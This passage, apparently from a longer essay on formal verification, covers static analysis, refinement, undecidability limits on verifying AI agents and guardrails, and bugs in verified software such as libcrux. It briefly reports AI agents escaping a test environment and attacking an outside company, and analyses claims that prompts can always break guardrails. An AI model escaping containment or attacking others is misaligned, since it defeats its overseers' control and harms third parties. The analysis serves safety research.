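An abstract interpretation tool starts from the program's source code and the possible ranges of its inputs. It runs the program on whole ranges of values at once and lists every operation that might go wrong. If the tool is sound and the list is empty, no error of the kinds it checks for can occur.

This method can raise false alarms. Suppose a tool records only a range for each variable of the corrected pump program. After one request, it correctly calculates that `given` is between 0 and 100. For the next request, the check guarantees that `r` is also between 0 and 100, so the tool calculates that their sum could be 200 and warns that the counter may exceed its limit. The check passes only if `given + r ≤ 100`, but separate ranges don't record that constraint. A tool that also tracks sums of two variables keeps the constraint and raises no alarm.

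Engineers at Airbus use Astrée, a tool of this kind that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. It looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, access beyond the end of an array, and overflow. It can flag an integer overflow even where the hardware would wrap the value round. In November 2003 it analysed the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, in 80 minutes and proved that none of these errors could occur, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. A similar analysis for the A380 took 14 hours and gave no false alarms, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019).

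Reaching zero alarms can take a lot of work. *Astrée*, a paper by two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describes a control program of about 200,000 lines that produced 467 alarms on the first run. Many arose because the Astrée tool overestimated the ranges for one widely used routine, in one case by a factor of 200. The tool's developers added a setting that made the estimates grow more slowly, which reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then set the tool to analyse another routine separately for each value of one variable, which left 11.

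One of the 11 alarms pointed to a real fault. The program checked that two inputs were large enough, then read them again to divide by their sum, by which time both could have dropped to zero. A test would have caught this only if the inputs had changed between the two reads. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

Their result depends on the range they gave for every input, the upper limit they set on how often the main loop runs, and the simplified descriptions they substituted for some external functions. It covers only run-time errors, so a program that steered an aircraft the wrong way would pass if it had none. For the pump, Astrée would check for overflow automatically, but it would check the 10 mL limit only if somebody wrote it into the program as an assertion.

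The method has done less well on code that runs several tasks at once. After four years of work, an extended version called AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of such avionics software, but it raised many alarms, according to the French research agency ANR's *INS*.

The US standards institute NIST tested the claim that Astrée is sound by running it on programs with known bugs, under a rule that a single incorrect finding would disqualify it. Astrée passed. The results from Astrée and a second tool, Frama-C, also revealed thousands of mistakes in NIST's list of the bugs. This is good evidence that Astrée is sound, but it has the same limits as any other test.

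### Refinement from specification to binary

The methods so far usually apply to source code or to a model, but a pump runs binary machine instructions. Refinement connects the two. The engineer describes the system at several levels, from the specification through a design and the source code to the binary, and proves for each neighbouring pair that the lower level does only what the upper level allows. If all the proofs succeed, then

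runs of the binary ⊆ runs of the source code ⊆ runs of the design ⊆ P

where ⊆ means "are all among" and P is the set of runs that satisfy the safety property. Each proof needs a rule for translating the states of one level into those of the next. For the pump, the rule might say that a certain byte of memory always equals the total that the design keeps as an ordinary number. The original check breaks this rule. After requests for 90 and 200 the byte holds 34, but the design's total is still 90, because the design adds ordinary numbers, gets 290 and refuses the second request.

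In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin proposes that an industrial safety standard require such a demonstration at every step, and lists what can go wrong when a developer proves only one. The team may have changed the design after it was verified. An automatic code generator may be faulty, or the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may subtly change the program's behaviour. Somebody may have altered the microcode, the processor's built-in instructions, so that the chip no longer does what the compiler assumes. Any unproved step breaks the chain of refinement, and the manufacturer has to rely on trust or tests for that step.

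### The theorem for the pump

With the corrected check, Manufacturer B can claim the following theorem: in every run, however long, the pump delivers at most 100 tenths of a millilitre (10 mL) in each clock hour. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- When the pump starts, the counter is at 0 and the pump has delivered nothing in that clock hour. If it delivers 8 mL, restarts at 2:30 and resets the counter, it can deliver another 10 mL before 3:00.
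- The clock signals each new hour once and on time, and no delivery is in progress at that moment.
- The software finishes one request before it starts the next. Otherwise, with 6 mL already given, two requests for 4 mL could both pass the check.
- Each request is a whole number from 0 to 255 and does not change between the check and the delivery.
- No other part of the software changes the counter or starts the motor.
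- For a request r, the motor pushes out at most r tenths of a millilitre, and the drug moves only when the motor turns. (If the motor can push out less, the proof uses d ≤ given in place of given = d.)
- The compiler and the processor carry out the source code exactly as the model says, including its eight-bit arithmetic.
- The program that accepted the proof was right to accept it.

Manufacturer B can replace some of these assumptions with further proofs, for example by verifying the code that queues requests or extending the refinement down to the binary. Hoare expected that proving the program, the compiler and the hardware correct would leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Confidence in an infusion pump is also limited by the motor and the tube, which a technician has to measure.

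## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

To prove the dose check safe, an engineer had to find an invariant and fix a faulty comparison. A hospital might prefer a program that reads any pump's code and reports, always correctly, whether the pump can ever exceed the 10 mL limit. If pump programs can use unlimited time and memory, no program can do this. This follows from Turing's 1936 work and a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953.

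### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks. Let C be a set of programs such that whenever two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs, and fail to finish on the same inputs, C contains both or neither. The theorem, as Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, state it, is in substance:

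an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to C only if C is empty or contains all programs

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm D could. Then we could write a program G that reads another program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If D predicts that it stops, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. When G reads its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D's prediction is wrong.

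Now suppose the hospital had an algorithm that correctly sorted all pump programs into safe and unsafe. Given any program M, somebody could write this pump program:

run M with the motor off; if M finishes, empty the reservoir

The pump delivers an overdose if M finishes and nothing if M runs forever, so it is safe exactly when M never stops. The hospital's algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

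*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives two conditions for this argument: some program must be able to break the rule, and running M first must neither break the rule nor prevent a later violation. The paper adds that the result is not quite Rice's theorem, because an overdose is an event during a run and Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes. But the proofs have the same form. In the proof of Rice's theorem, if a program that never finishes on any input is outside C, one picks a program Q inside C and writes a new program that runs M and then behaves like Q. The new program belongs to C exactly when M finishes. If the program that never finishes is inside C, one picks a Q outside C instead.

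M can be short and ordinary. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that no such number exists. A pump programmed to empty its reservoir on finding such a number would be safe if and only if the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test could find a fault only by running past that point.

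### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"No algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe." This is true, and the pump that runs M proves it.

Some programs can be proved safe, and the dose check is one of them. The halting problem does not interfere with its proof, because the invariant makes it unnecessary to predict any run. Kang and Kim call it a misreading of undecidability to conclude that nobody can prove a particular program safe.

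A verifier must fail on some safe programs if it is sound, works mechanically, and has to handle a language that can express any computation, without limits on time or memory. Suppose such a verifier eventually accepted every safe program. An engineer could run it alongside a search that tries every input for more and more steps, looking for a violation. One of the two would always succeed, and that would decide safety for every program, which is impossible. So the verifier must miss some safe programs, by rejecting them, giving up, or searching forever. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, an engineer could add them to it as a list, and it would then accept every safe program.

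This claim holds even without the word "useful", because a verifier that rejects every program is sound but misses every safe one. The claim does depend on soundness, since a verifier that accepts every program misses no safe programs.

### Writing programs so that a proof exists

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers choose which programs to write. In the pump that empties its reservoir if M finishes, an engineer can put the verified dose check between the program and the motor, so that the program can reach the motor only through the check. The check then blocks the command to empty the reservoir. The proof of the dose check applies whatever M does, so nobody needs to know whether M stops.

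Some widely used software works on this principle. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside the Linux kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program has to supply a proof with it. In Pérez-Acle's terms, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, but it does not have to classify every program.

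This approach also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small systems, using the crude rule that a system passes only if it contains no forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A programmer whose safe program fails can often rewrite it in a form that passes.

Kang and Kim likewise recommend that engineers design systems containing AI agents to have a proof of safety before deployment, rather than build them first and look for a proof afterwards. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" take a similar approach. A team that builds first may find a bug, or it may end up with a safe system that it can't prove safe, because some true statements about safety have no proof in a given formal theory.

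### Finite machines

Every real pump has finite memory, so the halting problem does not apply to it. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without a violation, it has repeated a state, and no violation will ever occur. A computer could in principle check every state, but a chip with only two kilobytes of memory has more than 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ states.

A cleverer checker can't always avoid this work. Suppose a checker is always right about whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then does the forbidden thing if the checker answers "safe" and nothing if it answers "unsafe". Any answer that arrived well before step T would be wrong, so the checker must take roughly as long on this program as running it for T steps would. For AI agents with bounded memory and running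 time, Franco and Gershenson find that safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

These results describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and apart from a few programs whose status he could not settle, every unsafe one misbehaved within 128 steps. Solvers also cope with some enormous real systems, as Rushby reported. (A trained neural network is finite too, and the practical limit on proofs about it is computing time.)

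### Fixed rules for AI agents

Several papers in 2026 applied such arguments to AI, and some drew much broader conclusions than others. All those below are preprints except Vassilev's, which appeared in a journal. Trying a theorem of this kind on a trivial system, such as a guardrail that blocks every request, can show what the theorem depends on.

Pérez-Acle's main theorem (November) concerns an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every entry in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", the rulebook for forbidden programs can be complete, because a recorded run proves a violation, but the rulebook for permitted programs can't. For the rules "never let the output depend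 on a secret" and "always answer eventually", neither rulebook can be complete. The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory.

The proof also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook can't be used to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program. Pérez-Acle built one such program for each of four simple certifiers, and each certifier failed to certify the program built for it.

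The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that is sound, meaning it admits no dangerous programs, and also admits every safe one. Soundness alone is still possible, since a rulebook that permits nothing is sound. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that he does not claim gatekeeping is hopeless.

Kang and Kim (November) ask whether a very good AI model could overcome undecidability by guessing where the exploits are. "This program has an exploit" is a Σ₁ statement, so one working exploit proves it, but "this program is safe" is a Π₁ statement about every input and every number of steps, so no finite list of passed tests can prove it. They prove that if a model proposes attacks, a checker tries them, and a computable rule determines when to stop, the search will find no exploit in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is.

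A tester that labels every program unsafe would never pass an unsafe one. The theorem excludes that tester by requiring a working exploit for every alarm, so it limits testing without false alarms but does not limit proofs. Kang and Kim apply the theorem to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about.

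### Guardrails and incompressible prompts

Two other papers rely on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound formal theory can't prove "K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough. Otherwise a short program could search the theory's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then output that x. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n that total is less than n, so x would have a program shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

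Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, a preprint from April, writes P(x) for the statement that x, a record of an AI system's input and output, complies with a policy. He proves that for any sound theory whose proofs a program can list, and for large enough n, the theory proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The theorem sets no limit on certifying compliance, so it does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity. If the policy permits everything, the theory can prove P(x) for every x in one line, and the theorem still holds, because the part the theory can't prove is K(x) > n. The same happens with a useful policy. A log of a pump's doses may be so irregular that no short program could produce it, yet checking it against the 10 mL limit takes only addition.

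In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of NIST, applies the same argument to the guardrails that block harmful prompts to a chatbot. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. His theorem is that for every proof checker, there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof. In his proof, that statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the guardrail policy already blocks. He concludes that any such policy will let some harmful prompts through.

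This conclusion does not follow, and the guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It meets the theorem's assumptions, and its checker can't prove some truths about program length, but it lets no prompt through. Vassilev's second theorem, for chatbots that accept prompts only up to a fixed length, has a further problem. In one of its two cases, the checker is working correctly, because the statement it fails to prove is false.

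NIST's news release of June 2026 claims that some prompt can always make an AI system ignore its rules, and that an attacker only has to find it. Help Net Security's headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, is equally broad. Both follow Vassilev's own reading of his proof, but the proof does not support that reading.

A theorem of this kind holds only if the guardrail is also required to let harmless requests through. Franco and Gershenson prove a result close to this for agents that run code. Their agent runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, asks to run a dangerous one. Whether a request to this agent is unsafe depends on whether the harmless program finishes, so no filter can block all the unsafe requests in advance and pass all the safe ones.

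Vassilev advises companies to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful attacks, such as those by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safety guarantee can last when a system modifies itself. He models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. His central theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the successor has the same safety status as the original.

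The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Without this assumption, the theorem would fail for a rule that changes nothing. It also assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule. This excludes the 10 mL limit, which an idle pump satisfies, but the same proof works if idle programs are safe and stay safe.

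By another of his theorems, a self-modifying system can, at every stage, pass a verifier's checks while breaking the rule. The theorem covers only verifiers that observe a finite number of behaviours and accept whenever all of them are correct. It does not cover a verifier that rejects everything or one that requires a proof about the code.

According to the preprint *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else if the proposed updates can refer to themselves. Such a gate is possible if there is a time limit and a finite number of proposals. A related preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), requires a successful gate to be useful as well as safe. The gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum over all future steps, while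 its chances of accepting a safe change must have an infinite sum. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but fails the second. A gate that accepts only changes with a sound proof also meets the first, and whether it meets the second depends on how many safe changes come with proofs.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a certificate that its safety will last. He infers this from the fact that no algorithm works for every system, but a proof may still exist for a particular one. Suppose a pump rewrites its dosing schedule every night but can change nothing else, and every dose must still pass the verified dose check. One proof covers all future versions, even if the pump's behaviour never settles. He could reply that the pump is not a general system, which he defines as one that can modify itself without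 restriction, and he does list restricted self-modification as a way to recover guarantees. But then his conclusion depends on that definition, and it would not apply to an AI system that could rewrite everything except a small verified part.

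## Bugs found in formally verified software

The proof of the dose check covers one line of Manufacturer B's software and assumes that the rest works. The verification boundary separates the code that a proof covers from the code that people trust without one. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply, so it includes the specification, compiler, hardware and proof checker as well as the unproved code.

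People have found bugs in several well-known verified systems. Where those bugs lay is better evidence about verification than how many there were.

### A kernel and a compiler

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the processor and memory on behalf of every other program. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof by refinement that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of them spent on methods and tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

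Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the compiler, hardware, assembly code, cache-management code and boot code were correct. The proof covered the rest of the kernel. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the binary, so it no longer assumed the compiler was correct.

Testing, early use and static analysis had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the attempt to prove the code correct exposed another 144. Most of the 144 were small errors, such as typos and misread specifications, because an earlier stage of the proof had already removed design mistakes.

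CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct. If a source program stays within what C defines, the compiled program behaves as the source allows. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. Its tool, Csmith, writes random valid C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the results. If two compiled versions give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong.

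Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, at some point crashed or silently produced wrong code. They found optimisation errors in every compiler except CompCert, whose wrong-code errors came from its unverified front end. By early 2011, they had tested the newest version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding any more wrong-code errors.

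Another CompCert fault was in its model of the processor. The compiler could emit a PowerPC instruction with an offset too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The formal model set no limit on the offset because the developers expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject such values. The assembler did reject them, so users got a failed build rather than a faulty program. The pump's eight-bit counter had the same kind of fault, but no later check to catch it.

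### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim, the thin unverified layer that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Verdi, for example, a client could hide extra commands inside a request because the code that converted requests to text did not handle special characters. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the tools that run the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and were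 the reason for the proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues searched hardest at the interfaces, where they expected bugs, so their count of 16 bugs outside the verified protocol code and none within it is a biased comparison. Still, the eleven shim bugs were mostly mundane, and ordinary tests could have caught many of them.

### lean-zip

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved theorems about it in the proof language Lean. One of the main theorems is

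decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data shorter than one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. Its author stripped out the theorems and the documentation, so that the AI model Claude would not learn that the code was verified, and set Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in endless mutated files, for about 19 hours. After 105 million runs, they had found no memory error in the library's own code.

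They did find a memory error beneath the verified code, in the Lean runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the runtime then reads a file of up to n bytes into a space of 23 bytes. An attacker can cause this with a 156-byte ZIP file that declares an extremely large size for its contents. The error affected every version of Lean 4 released by then.

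The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no proof covered. The parser accepts the size declared in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. Lean is a memory-safe language, so the absence of memory errors owes a lot to the language and would probably have held without the theorem. The theorem is also narrower than the post's gloss that this pair of functions is entirely correct. It covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. (The library has further proofs about the compression format.)

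### The record of HACL*

Cryptographic code is a natural candidate for proof because it is small, mathematical and under attack. HACL* is a cryptographic library from Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, and parts of it run in Firefox and Linux. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), who helped build the library, reviews its nine years in use.

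The researchers wrote 245,000 lines in the proof language F*, which a compiler turned into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Another 1,800 lines of C have no proof. The team twice found a mistake in a specification and had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproved lines, for instance in how they handled the byte order of some processors. These lines make up about 1.3% of the output but contained most of the problems found, although Bhargavan gives no exact count.

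*Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis that found 0.45 published vulnerabilities for every thousand lines added to NSS, the cryptographic library in Firefox. At that rate, 135,000 lines written without proofs would lead to about 60 published vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose, since NSS contains much more than cryptographic arithmetic and more people have searched it for vulnerabilities.

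### The libcrux dispute

Bhargavan co-founded Cryspen, a company that develops a newer library, libcrux, in the programming language Rust. Libcrux combines code from HACL* with new implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, where Cryspen proves properties of the code.

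In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the consultancy Symbolic Software, began to publish bugs in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. In *Verification Theatre*, last revised in June, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what a publisher claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

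**Unverified code.** Outside sources confirm some of the nine bugs. In November 2025 a user noticed that the same seed produced different keys on different machines. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) traces this to an "unverified fallback" for chips that lack a certain instruction. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms a second bug. An ML-DSA verifier must reject a signature if any number in it is too large. The limit is 130,994 for the smallest version of the scheme, but libcrux compared the numbers with 262,066. The check could never fail, because the format can't express a number above 131,072. GitLab's *libcrux* (2026) confirms a third bug, a missing check on another part of the signature.

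The worst of the nine may be a counter in hpke-rs. Each encrypted message needs a number, called a nonce, that never repeats. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the library stored this number in 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages with one key, which few users send, it would wrap round to zero, and an attacker could begin to recover messages. In another case, the verified decryption code correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but an unverified wrapper turned the error into a crash.

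Bernstein, who belongs to neither company, doesn't consider the two ML-DSA bugs severe. They let somebody alter a valid signature, or make two programs disagree about whether a signature is valid, but they don't let an attacker sign a new message. He adds that Firefox and OpenSSH use libcrux but had not rolled out ML-DSA when he last checked.

**Specifications and proofs.** The other four need more careful description, because calling them vulnerabilities suggests that somebody could exploit them. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them. ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space and later expands them, which involves dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half the divisor used in the compression function. With d = 4,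 the specification expands 0 to 104 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. The error is real, but the claim is slightly wrong, since for d = 11 the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. A second specification omits a necessary conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The third fault is a lemma that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit.

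Symbolic Software acknowledges that the Rust program was right in both cases where the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that the program met its specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. Completed proofs could not have confirmed the program against the wrong definition, as Symbolic Software's post also argues they would have, because the two disagree. According to Symbolic Software, the mistakes survived because Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them, and no automated run ever changed those settings. Cryspen still marked the modules as verified for correctness in its status table.

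The fourth fault is in a specification that Cryspen uses for proofs about ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) shows that the specification's function for multiplying x by y computes x times x. The file also contains unproved axioms that describe correct multiplication, and these contradict the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on them is worthless. A contradiction allows a proof of anything, but the file hides the function's definition from the solver, so the solver uses only the axioms. Those axioms match the real chip, which multiplies correctly. A proof that never uses the definition is therefore more trustworthy than Symbolic Software claims, though proofs should not have to rely on the definition staying hidden.

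Bhargavan answered the first batch of findings for Cryspen in a post on 12 February. He wrote that verified libraries will still have bugs, that not all of libcrux is verified, and that users must also trust the compilers, hax and F*. He took the blame for the faulty fallback himself. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

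Symbolic Software replied the same day, citing the two faulty specifications and the false lemma. If "code" means the program that runs, none of the four faults refutes Bhargavan's first statement. But that statement is reassuring only if the code in question has a checked proof, and some of it apparently did not. His second statement conflicts directly with the build settings that Symbolic Software quotes. Anyone can read the files that contain those settings, so Symbolic Software has the better evidence on this point.

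A later bug might refute the first statement. RustSec's May 2026 advisory, *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case*, reports that code for common Intel-type processors could accept an invalid signature made with a malicious key. Symbolic Software's list of verified ML-DSA modules includes arithmetic for those processors. It is unclear whether the listed modules contained the faulty function, or whether any proof there went beyond showing that the code doesn't crash.

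Cryspen's advertising claimed more than Bhargavan did. Bernstein quotes its website as calling the implementations "panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent", with no mention of unverified parts. Cryspen's *ML-KEM*, the description that came with the code in early February, was more specific, but listed serialisation and the high-level algorithms as formally verified. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the proofs for some of these modules without checking them. Bhargavan promised clearer documentation, and Docs.rs' *libcrux* now shows each component's verification status.

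Symbolic Software's texts have problems too. Its first post paraphrases Cryspen's marketing as "free of bugs" and later puts the phrase in quotation marks, as if Cryspen had written it. In the version of its 12 February reply now online, Symbolic Software accuses Bhargavan of ignoring four of six vulnerabilities. One of the four is the decryption crash, which, according to a note in the first post, dates from after that post's publication. Symbolic Software's running total on 17 February was still too low to include it, so Bhargavan probably could not have known about it when he wrote. The criticism holds for the other three, which include the repeating nonce.

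The first two ML-DSA findings also no longer apply to libcrux, since Cryspen fixed both on 4 March and credited the discoverer. Symbolic Software (2026) complains that Cryspen had earlier closed four submissions containing fixes.

Both companies have money at stake. According to Cryspen's *About us*, it was founded in 2021 to bring verification tools from research laboratories into commercial software, so its business depends on people valuing proofs. (Later copies of Kobeissi's texts name a different company because the cryptographic engineering business became a spin-off called CE Labs in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).) Symbolic Software sells security audits and ended its February reply with an invitation to hire it. In May Symbolic Software (2026) released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, and advertised that it was faster. These interests are a reason to discount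 the adjectives on both sides, but they don't change what the code does, and readers can check the quoted lines for themselves.

### A gap in the translation

In April, Kobeissi turned from the library to hax, which translates Rust programs into F*. If the F* version of a program differs from the Rust version, a correct proof about the F* version may not apply to the Rust code that people run. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) presents five small programs that show such gaps, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains how they work.

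One gap is that Hax assumes a program stops when an addition overflows. Rust does this in debug builds, but in the release builds that users normally receive, the sum wraps around. This causes harm only if another part of the program passes the verified function numbers that it does not allow for.

In another program, one line sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line tells F* to assume that the bit is clear. F* can prove anything from these contradictory facts, so it accepts the program. A third program rotates the bits of a number by 16 places, as an encryption standard requires. Hax gives F* no description of what rotation does, so F* would also accept a rotation by 15.

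F* fully verified three of the five programs, including the one with the false assumption. But Kobeissi wrote all five to demonstrate a gap, so they are not evidence that libcrux contains such errors. Searching the code for the word "assume" would reveal the false assumption, and ordinary test values would catch the wrong rotation. Kobeissi also found that hax works as claimed on simple functions whose loops have fixed limits, and that F* rejected code that broke its stated conditions.

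The fault an honest developer is most likely to encounter involves loops that repeat until some condition is true. F* needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass. If the developer doesn't supply one, hax uses the constant 0, and F* can then prove nothing about what the loop does. An ML-DSA signer uses such a loop to discard signatures that would leak the secret key. Kobeissi reported the fault to the maintainers before publishing and describes the fix as a one-line change.

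### How many errors the proofs removed

In these cases, with the possible exception of the May advisory, nobody found that a program with a checked correctness proof had computed something its specification forbade. The bugs were in front ends, shims, parsers, wrappers, runtimes, specifications and proof tools.

That track record shows only apparent safety, and it is much stronger for some systems than for others. CompCert withstood six CPU-years of testing by a tool that had found bugs in every other compiler it tested, while lean-zip withstood one night of fuzzing.

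Careful programming probably doesn't explain why the verified parts had fewer bugs, because the same teams wrote the unverified parts, often in the same months. The proofs also tended to cover the harder material, such as optimisation, distributed protocols and the arithmetic of encryption. A stronger alternative explanation is that code at the edge of these systems has to deal with networks, disks and malicious files, which are hard to describe formally. That difficulty is partly why the code has no proof, and it might also lead to more bugs.

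Proofs can exclude some errors that would be hard to catch in any other way. Bernstein describes one in the first official version of the scheme that became ML-DSA. The program used the same secret random value for two neighbouring numbers instead of drawing two. Its signatures were still valid, and it passed the tests that came with it. Bernstein put the same error into ML-DSA, which takes only one mistyped index, and recovered a working key from two signatures in one second on a laptop. If someone runs a proof that the signer follows the standard, it will fail on that program.

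### What a publisher has to disclose

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure at the boundary in both, but the projects differed greatly in how they document their scope and whether they run their proofs automatically. In a talk, Amazon Web Services (2026) presented a file named SOUNDNESS.md, organized around three questions: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof infrastructure is sound.

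Those questions are a good start, but a user also needs details that can be checked. The cases above suggest at least these:

- The property that the proof establishes for each module. "Never crashes" is much weaker than "follows the standard", and the word "verified" can mean either.
- The specification itself, and how somebody tested it. Running Cryspen's expansion function on the input 0 would have revealed the wrong constant.
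- Everything accepted without proof, including axioms, assumptions written into the code, skipped modules, translators and runtimes.
- A public record that the proof checker processed every proof for the exact version on sale, with the build settings and the processors that the result covers.

The last item is the easiest to provide, and it would have prevented much of the libcrux dispute. A reader can't tell from a table of "yes" entries whether anybody ran the proofs.

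Manufacturer B would have to disclose that its theorem covers the pump's dose check, that the dose limit applies to each clock hour, and that nobody has proved anything about the keypad code. A hospital with this statement knows to spend its testing time on the keypad, although the shorter claim "formally verified infusion pump" would be better marketing.

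## Wrong specifications and wrong assumptions about the world

Manufacturer B proved that its pump delivers at most 10 mL in each clock hour. The theorem still holds if a patient gets 10 mL at 12:59 and another 10 mL at 13:01. The program, the proof and the proof checker all worked, but the specification allows 20 mL in two minutes, which the hospital meant to forbid.

### The limit for any 60 minutes

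Let D(t) be the total that the pump has delivered by time t, in tenths of a millilitre, with t in minutes and D(t) = 0 before the pump starts. The hospital needed this property:

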